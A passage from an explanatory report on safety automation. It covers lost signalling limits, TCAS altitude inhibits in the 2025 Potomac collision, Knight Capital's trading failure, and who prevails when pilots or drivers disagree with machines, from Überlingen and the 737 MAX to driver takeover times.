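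The lost limits dated from 2014 to 2016, although under the industry's standard a temporary limit should not normally last more than six months. Network Rail had kept them as temporary because it hoped to close or improve the crossings. If it had made them permanent, the restart would not have erased them. RAIB made no recommendation about this because it believed ETCS should have protected temporary limits as well as it protected permanent ones.

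After each automatic restart, staff at Machynlleth now trigger a second restart themselves. They check on the display that the limits have loaded, then confirm it with a data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the limits. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the rail regulator ORR, reports that ORR has closed the last two of RAIB's five recommendations and plans no further action on them.

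### Inhibit conditions and the Washington collision

Some settings determine where protection stops. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS was working and gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but it gave no resolution advisory as the two aircraft kept converging.

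The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was already below 900 feet, so its crew received only a traffic advisory. They had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with the landing. The advisory consisted of the words "Traffic, traffic", so they would have had to look at a display to locate the other aircraft.

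TCAS restricts advisories near the ground for good reasons. Following an instruction to descend could take an aircraft into the ground, so TCAS stops giving that instruction at a somewhat higher altitude than others. Pilots near airports also often agree to keep apart by sight, which TCAS cannot detect. The NTSB's presentation on the aircraft's systems, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), describes the altitude limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

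One source of those alerts is now easier to avoid. When engineers set the altitudes, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders, the radio devices that reply to TCAS signals, can report whether an aircraft is on the ground. The NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the altitudes to make use of this information.

The limits also left a gap where aircraft regularly crossed. A helicopter route ran along the river at a maximum of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to the runway, and closer if it flew further west. The FAA, which published the route, had not designed it to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, although some Army pilots believed it had. Pilots and controllers therefore had to maintain the separation at heights where TCAS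 could not give an instruction.

The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its altitude limits and alert criteria. The board believed the crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision.

Newer equipment would not have solved the problem by itself. ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS for airliners, has had an American standard since 2018, but no airline was using it when the NTSB reported. In simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS but still gave no resolution advisory, because its designers had kept the same altitude limits. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulations, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. When they simulated the Black Hawk with ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, the risk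 fell by more than half with no change to the jet's limits.

These simulations show how much a lower limit could have helped in this accident, but not how many needless advisories it would cause in other encounters. Around Reagan National alone, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Nearly all of these encounters ended safely, and a sudden instruction to climb during some of them could have created a new danger. ACAS Xa may work better with a lower limit, since FAA studies found that it reduces alerts by 65 per cent. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first, and to require them on existing aircraft if the evaluation finds them safe.

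The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, but CNN notes that the board cannot force anyone to adopt them. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB*, an article on the aviation site AVweb, that in September 2026 the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. One of the 11 concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In the NTSB's simulation, it would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA had not said whether it would require the equipment.

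The NTSB objected that one bill in Congress would only require the FAA to evaluate whether lower altitude limits were feasible and a committee to consider the results, whereas the NTSB had recommended a requirement to refit aircraft. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating over compulsory ADS-B In on 19 November. A National Academies study published the day before had also called for better collision-avoidance systems.

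### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had several limits on its trading in August 2012, but none of them could stop the fault that cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

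Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012, it began installing new code on the program's eight servers to prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

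Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the new scheme started on 1 August 2012, orders with the reused marker activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

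In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

The existing limits failed for different reasons:

- Knight checked customers' orders for errors before they reached SMARS. These orders were correct, and the fault arose afterwards. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.
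- A price limit blocked orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the best available price. It did nothing about large numbers of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as these 212 had.
- Some trading groups had limits on their positions, the net amounts of stock they held or owed. These limits ignored orders that had been sent but not yet completed.
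- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. Exceeding it did not stop any orders.

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after trades had happened. It displayed no limits and gave no automatic alerts, so the person watching had to remember each limit. When trading was heavy, its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior staff saw positions growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

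Even with a perfect display, Knight's staff would have had little time to react. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. Only an automatic limit could have stopped the orders in time to keep the loss small.

The staff's first attempts at repair made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the marker switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program from the market. Earlier, from about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

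### Limits before the trade

In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, and the rule was in force when Knight's software failed. The *market-access rule*, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. They must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The limits apply to each customer as a whole and to the broker as a whole. The controls must also catch orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates.

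With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who trades through the broker's connection cannot raise its own limit or route orders around it.

A capital limit of this kind has to include trades that might still happen. A simple version for purchases allows an order only if

value already bought + value of outstanding orders + value of new order ≤ limit

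Suppose the limit is $2 million and a trader has bought $1.5 million of shares, with another $1 million on order. A check that counts only completed purchases would allow a further $100,000 order, although the total could then reach $2.6 million. The formula would block that order, and it would already have blocked some of the outstanding ones.

The rule also requires a firm to describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's description left out important systems. Its first review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

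Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier accident, in October 2011, because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other programs could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August 2012 failure, in the agency's first case under the market-access rule.

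### Finding errors before they matter

Different errors in the settings need different checks:

| Error | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A driver enters stronger brakes than the train has | A brake test on the train itself |
| Stale value | The TCAS altitude limits remain unchanged after transponders improve | A review date, with a record of why someone chose the value |
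| Lost value | The Cambrian speed limits disappear in a restart | An independent reading of what the trains receive |
| Right value outside its intended conditions | A limit meant to prevent nuisance alerts applies where helicopters cross an approach | A new review whenever routes or traffic change |
| No limit on the quantity that mattered | Knight limits order prices but not its total exposure | A list of possible losses, with the control that would stop each one |

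People soon notice a limit that is too strict, because trains run late or pilots get needless alerts. A limit that is too loose or missing may cause no trouble for years. An organisation that changes its settings only when people complain will therefore tend to loosen them. To find limits that are too loose or missing, it has to run tests, such as sending a test train towards a speed restriction or a batch of duplicate orders through a copy of the trading system.

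## Deciding who prevails when person and machine disagree

An operator can disagree with a machine even when its settings are right. A driver may press the accelerator while the car is braking automatically, and a controller may tell a crew to descend while TCAS issues a climb command. Nobody has time to discuss the conflict when it happens, so designers and regulators have to decide beforehand which command takes effect.

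### Four ways to divide authority

| Arrangement | Example | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | TCAS resolution advisory | Follow the advice or ignore it |
| The machine acts unless someone vetoes it | Automatic emergency descent on the Airbus A350 | Stop it during a countdown |
| The machine acts, but the person can overpower it | AEB | Steer or press the accelerator |
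| The machine acts and the person cannot overpower it | ETCS emergency braking | Wait until the system releases the brake |

A machine that only gives advice leaves the person most free to act on information the machine lacks. But the person has to understand the advice, believe it and carry it out in the time available, and may be getting different advice from somebody else.

With a veto, the machine can act without the person's approval unless the person stops it. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes an example on the A350. When the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft alerts the crew, and if they do not react within 15 seconds, it switches on the autopilot and starts a rapid descent. People without oxygen at cruising altitude soon become confused and pass out, so a crew that does not react has probably lost the ability to act. A 15-second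 wait would be too long for a car two seconds from a collision.

If the machine acts at once but the person can override it, the countdown is not needed. The person then has to recognise a false intervention and know how to end it. A machine that nobody can override also protects people from their own wrong actions, but its designers have to be right about every situation in which it acts.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued for years against the principle that a human must always have the final say. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. Above a certain speed, the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway and must take off. If an engine fails just below that speed, the crew must notice the failure, decide whether to stop, and act, all while the aircraft is travelling at nearly 80 metres a second. Inagaki used a probability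 model to analyse this choice and concluded that authority should pass between crew and computer according to the situation, and that the computer must have it when the crew cannot respond in time. He and two colleagues also proposed adding a level between six and seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts without offering a veto but announces what it is doing as it starts, to avoid surprising the person.

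The FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* similarly argues that it makes little sense for an aircraft's safety system to ask the pilot for permission to intervene, because whatever led the pilot into danger is probably still affecting them. A disoriented pilot may give the wrong answer, and a busy one would have another button to press. Intervening without permission conflicts with air law, which gives the pilot in command ultimate responsibility for the flight. But LeClair and colleagues point out that regulators have already certified light aircraft in which the autopilot engages automatically in an emergency and even lands. For ground avoidance, they would require a system that works without any human action but that the pilot can disconnect immediately.

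The usual reply to Inagaki is that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that only the person on the spot can handle the ones they missed. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, takes this view in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025). It wants pilots to be able to undo any automatic mode change they judge unsafe and to disengage any malfunctioning system completely. It also says that taking over should not require "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength".

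Under the threshold rule, the machine should ignore an override if the probability that the intervention was necessary exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is again the loss from a needless intervention and *L* the loss from a missed one. Suppose a system intervenes 1,000 times, and half of the interventions are necessary. Drivers override 450 of the 500 needless ones and, by mistake, 50 of the 500 necessary ones. Of the overridden interventions, 10 per cent were therefore necessary. If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the machine should ignore all the overrides.

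But that ratio treats a needless intervention as a brief annoyance, which may be true only because somebody can end it. A car that stops on a level crossing and cannot be driven off is dangerous. If *C* is a fifth of *L*, the threshold is about 17 per cent and the driver should prevail. If a false intervention can kill as many people as a missed one, the threshold is 50 per cent. Inagaki's argument is therefore most convincing where the person can do nothing useful, and the pilots' argument is most convincing where a false intervention could be fatal.

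### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing have traditionally differed on whether the pilot or the computer should prevail. In a modern airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has used these computers to impose *hard limits*, which the pilot cannot exceed. In normal mode with the flaps up, the computers limit an A320 to 2.5 g and to 67 degrees of bank, the angle at which a level turn needs about 2.5 g. They also keep the wing's *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, below the point where the wing would stall and lose lift.

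Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has *soft limits*. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further. The control column also becomes heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall.

A hard limit is useful to a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that point by feel and may pull too little or too much.

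A soft limit lets the pilot use the aircraft's reserve strength. Regulators require an airliner to withstand 2.5 g without permanent damage and one and a half times that load, 3.75 g, without breaking. At 300 knots in a 30-degree dive, the pull-up formula gives a height loss of about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 415 feet at 3.5 g. Pulling 3.5 g could permanently damage the aircraft, but a pilot about to hit the ground would accept that to save 265 feet.

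Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. A computer that held the aircraft to 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but it might also have stopped the aircraft from rolling over, so the case does not settle the argument.

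### Overriding automatic braking in a car

UN Regulation 152 lets the driver take control from the automatic braking system at any time through a "conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to the 2020 text reproduced by the automotive data service MarkLines. Regulation 131, which covers lorries and buses, contains the same clause, according to the EU's legal database EUR-Lex. Under Regulation 131, false braking should also not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

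A car measures the positions of the pedals and steering wheel, which don't show whether an action is conscious. A driver who has seen a gap will turn the wheel, but a startled driver may also jerk it. Someone who means to brake but hits the accelerator will press it hard, and the car will register this as a kick-down, the full press drivers use to accelerate quickly. If a light touch is enough to cancel automatic braking, panicking drivers will cancel it by accident. But if cancelling takes great effort, a driver whose car is braking for a shadow will have to struggle to override it while a lorry approaches from behind.

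Designers can have the car check other signs, such as how fast the pedal moved, how long the driver keeps it down, and whether the car is steering towards free road. The car can keep braking while it checks. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a half-second check slows a driver who had good reason to override the system by about 14 kilometres an hour. If the car instead stops braking during the check and the override turns out to be a mistake, it cannot recover the lost half second of braking.

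In one situation, regulators have decided that the system should prevail over the driver. UN Regulation 175, which they adopted in 2024, covers systems that restrain a stationary car when the driver stamps on the accelerator with an obstacle close ahead. Hardly anyone does this on purpose, and a mistaken intervention does little harm because the car is not moving.

Switching protection off for the rest of a drive need not be as quick as overriding it once. A 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* would require at least two deliberate actions from the driver in cars where turning off stability control also turns off AEB. Two actions would be reasonable before a journey but too slow in an emergency. Regulators are still working on the wider problem, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activations and driver intervention.

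### Cancelling an Auto GCAS recovery

Fighter pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the designers of Auto GCAS first gave it to them without restriction. The designers changed their minds after flight tests in 1998. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reposted *Aviation Week* article, quotes Mark Skoog, then the Air Force's test director, as saying that when the pilot moved the stick the wrong way during a recovery, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet from an override of 0.3 seconds. In a demonstration with a simulated unconscious pilot, the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet a second and cleared the test's minimum altitude by 280 feet. A delay of 0.3 seconds at that rate would use up 270 feet of that margin.

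The team therefore designed the system to respond differently depending on which way the pilot moved the stick. During a recovery, the pilot could not roll or yaw the aircraft but could pull harder, up to the limit on angle of attack. To cancel the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. A startled or slumping pilot is less likely to do either by accident than to nudge the stick sideways.

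Auto GCAS lets pilots pull harder than it does, and the first pilot it saved in service did so. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he pulled 7 g instead of the automatic 5 and levelled out with 1,680 feet to spare. Without his help, the aircraft would have sunk about 1,300 feet lower.

Acting late also helps Auto GCAS avoid disagreements with the pilot. In the tests, pilots who could see the ground typically pulled up with about 1.5 seconds to spare. Auto GCAS waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have acted, so inaction is good evidence that the pilot is unaware or unconscious. A car's braking system has much weaker evidence, because a driver who is about to swerve may not have moved yet.

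Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which reduces both the protection and how often they might want to cancel it.

### Überlingen

TCAS only gives advice, so a rule must tell the crew what to do when a controller gives different advice. In 2002 the rules were unclear. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) described the consequences in its 2004 report on the collision near Überlingen.

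On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was working at two desks. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew began to do so. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

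The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

TCAS had coordinated the two instructions correctly. If both crews had followed them, the aircraft would have moved apart. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored TCAS, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. When several people have to act together, they need the same rule for whether the person or the machine prevails, even if that rule is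 sometimes wrong.

The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Conflicting instructions had already led to a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

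In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot has reported an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

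TCAS now takes precedence over the controller, who has older information and cannot see the instructions the other crew is getting from its TCAS. The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse to follow TCAS's instructions. Engineers also improved the software, and version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, hard limits responded to false data aboard a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2011.

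The A330 has three units that supply its flight computers with data, including the angle of attack. One of them began to send short bursts of false values. When one reading differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single burst, but if a second burst was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the false value. In this way they accepted a reading of about 50 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing would stall.

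The computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, to push the nose down and prevent the stall that this figure implied. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, which at first had no effect. The false command lasted less than two seconds, but the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. A second, smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

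The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus changed the software so that the same pattern of bursts could not cause the same error again. The episode is weak evidence against hard limits in general, since nobody can count the stalls the limits prevented in those hours. But it shows why *C* needs to include the harm from an intervention the pilot cannot stop.

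Comparing several sensors does not help if most of them are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position after take-off from Bilbao, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft pitched down and lost about 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back and later switched off one of the data units, which put the computers into a mode without the hard limits. The crew could overrule the machine, but they had to work out how in flight, with help from the ground.

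### The 737 MAX

A pilot can have final authority over an autopilot in principle and still fail to override it. A clear early example is the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. One of the crew had accidentally put the autopilot into the wrong mode, and it adjusted the tail to make the aircraft climb while the crew pushed the control column forward to continue landing. US rules for airliners (eCFR) now forbid an autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it.

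Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it lowered the nose by moving the whole horizontal tail, the *stabiliser*. The pilot's control column moves only the elevators at the back edge of the stabiliser, so a badly set stabiliser can overpower a pilot who is pulling as hard as possible.

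MCAS took its angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. Boeing first designed it to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring high acceleration as well as a high angle of attack to trigger it. The pilots could stop a movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS. Only a pair of cut-out switches could keep it off, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

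On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report, the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before he handed over to the first officer, who did less to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people aboard died. The crew of its previous flight had faced the same fault and stopped MCAS with the cut-out switches.

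Boeing accepted the single sensor because it assumed that pilots would recognise a false movement and correct it within three or four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, which is about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 in just over nine. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives revealed that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the failure had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. On the Lion Air flight, the control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

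In the second crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew did use the cut-out switches, but these also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS lowered the nose again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. The American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part but argued that the report neglected the crew's handling of thrust and speed.

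The pilots of these flights did not have final authority by IFALPA's standard, because taking over required exceptional strength and alertness. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and switches itself off if their readings disagree. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

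### Shared and traded control

All these arrangements need a rule for who prevails because they are designed for cases where person and machine try to control the same thing at the same time. An alternative is to let both act and add their inputs together. Sheridan and Verplank called this *shared control*, as opposed to *traded control*, in which person and machine take turns, as with AEB. Auto GCAS is also traded control, even if it lets the pilot add to its pull.

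In a car, the driver and the machine usually share control by both applying force to the steering wheel. If the machine turns the wheel to the right with 2 newton metres and the driver turns it to the left with 3, it moves as if one person were turning it to the left with 1. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and resist a little or a lot. The X-62 filter similarly combined two commands, but it did so electronically, without forces that let the pilot feel what the computer was doing.

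A driver can use shared and traded control at the same time. If the steering wheel guides the driver's hands while cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the steering is shared and the speed is traded. De Winter and colleagues do not count a warning as shared control, because the person still has to do everything. They also exclude the computers that stabilise some fighter jets, because a pilot could not do that task alone.

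De Winter and colleagues spent ten years debating the two methods in front of their students in Delft, and then published the debate. They began with six known problems of automation:

- People lose track of the situation or of the mode the machine is in.
- They lose their skills through lack of practice.
- They have too little to do, and then suddenly too much.
- They take more risks because they feel protected.
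- They rely on the automation where they should not.
- They refuse to use it where it would help.

One author argued that shared control, in which the automation applies guiding forces to the controls, could remedy these problems. The driver steers all the time, so there is no sudden handover when the automation reaches its limits, and a driver whose hands are on the wheel can catch its errors. Another author replied that traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns, would do more for road safety. Earlier work by de Winter had found that shared control performs only slightly better than a driver alone. Defenders of shared control answer that it is meant to keep the driver involved rather than to improve performance.

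One proposed compromise is to use traded control in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. On an empty motorway, a machine that can do the whole task gains little from a driver's help. In busier traffic, it makes more mistakes that a driver could correct. The evidence for this is thin, since only a few studies have compared the two methods directly. Good evidence on skill loss from automation is also scarce, because an experiment would have to make one group work only with automation and another only without it for a long time.

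Under shared control, a faulty assistant can still change what the operator does. Some designs adjust the amount of help to the operator's workload, which they estimate from how much the operator is moving the controls. But a faulty assistant changes the flight path, which changes how the pilot moves the controls. The filter that adjusts the help may then treat the new workload as normal and keep letting the faulty commands through.

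Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, propose to measure the assistant against a pilot who has no help. While the aircraft flies, a computer simulates the same task with the pilot alone. The filter keeps the real pilot's workload within a band around the simulated pilot's. It also limits the difference *e* between the real flight and the simulated one:

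*e*ᵀ*We* ≤ η²

The matrix *W* weights each part of the difference by its effect on the pilot's later commands, and the designer chooses η, the size of the permitted deviation. The filter passes on whichever command within these limits is closest to the assistant's. There is always such a command, because the filter can reduce the assistance to zero and leave the pilot to fly alone.

They tested the filter in a simulation of an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how the average tracking error changed compared with a pilot flying alone.

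| Assistant | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Command drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Command stays frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Command has the wrong sign | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Command is 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm in every case, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of a working assistant. A looser limit would preserve more of that benefit but let through more faults.

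Uzun and Yildiz mention MCAS as an example of a fixed division of authority that failed when the data were false, though they did not simulate it. Their tests used a short set of equations in place of a human pilot. Their method also assumes that the pilot can fly safely alone. It would make a faulty assistant harmless to an alert pilot, but over Arizona, where the student was unconscious, it would have made the computer's actions depend on what a healthy student was supposed to be doing.

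## What people can do in the seconds left to them

Most rules for override and takeover assume a person who is awake, watching and quick enough to act. Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct MCAS within four seconds shows the danger of not testing this properly. Researchers have measured human response most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. When such a car meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a symbol on the display. On the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering association, a level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, while a level 3 driver may read or play a game but must take over on request.

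### Takeover times

Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers often count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies. In urgent situations, drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds to take over from the automation, and in some cases up to 15, according to a summary of the review in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019). Without time pressure, the median was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what else the driver was doing.

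*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of how long drivers take to resume control from automated driving, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Age had no consistent effect.

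Drivers take longer to take over control when they have more time to do it. In experiments that compared a longer time budget with a shorter one, the longer budget added 1.35 seconds to the takeover time on average. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how much of a hurry the driver felt, so a designer can't treat it as a fixed delay like the build-up time of a brake.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and these drivers need the most protection. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond to a non-urgent request, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which rises steeply and has a long tail of slow responses, the shares of drivers yet to respond would be as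 follows.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 56% |
| 5 s | 18% |
| 7 s | 5% |
| 10 s | 0.8% |

A time budget equal to the average would leave more than a third of these drivers too late.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. One likely reason this is shorter than in the simulator studies is that manufacturers use trained test drivers who are watching for trouble, while most simulator studies give people something else to do.

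Some cars give much less warning than any of these drivers would need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, so drivers of these cars have to notice the problem themselves.

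### First input and good control

A driver can grab the wheel quickly without knowing where to steer. Eriksson and colleagues examined these two steps separately in a simulator with 25 drivers. The car was travelling at 110 kilometres an hour behind a much slower vehicle, and it signalled the driver to take over 12 seconds before it would have hit that vehicle. Faster traffic was approaching in the left lane. The driver sometimes had room to move over, but at other times braking was the only safe choice.

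All drivers felt a vibration in the seat. In some trials the simulator also drew a coloured surface on the road to show whether the left lane was free, or an arrow to show what to do. These displays did not significantly speed up the first reaction, but drivers made more correct decisions with them. Reaching for the controls is close to a reflex, but drivers have to know about the traffic to choose between braking and changing lane.

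Time budgets therefore need to cover much more than the first input. Liang and colleagues compared the budgets that experimenters had recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with the takeover times in the same experiments. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budgets allowed another 6.00 seconds. If the budget is much longer, though, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the very early request as a false alarm.

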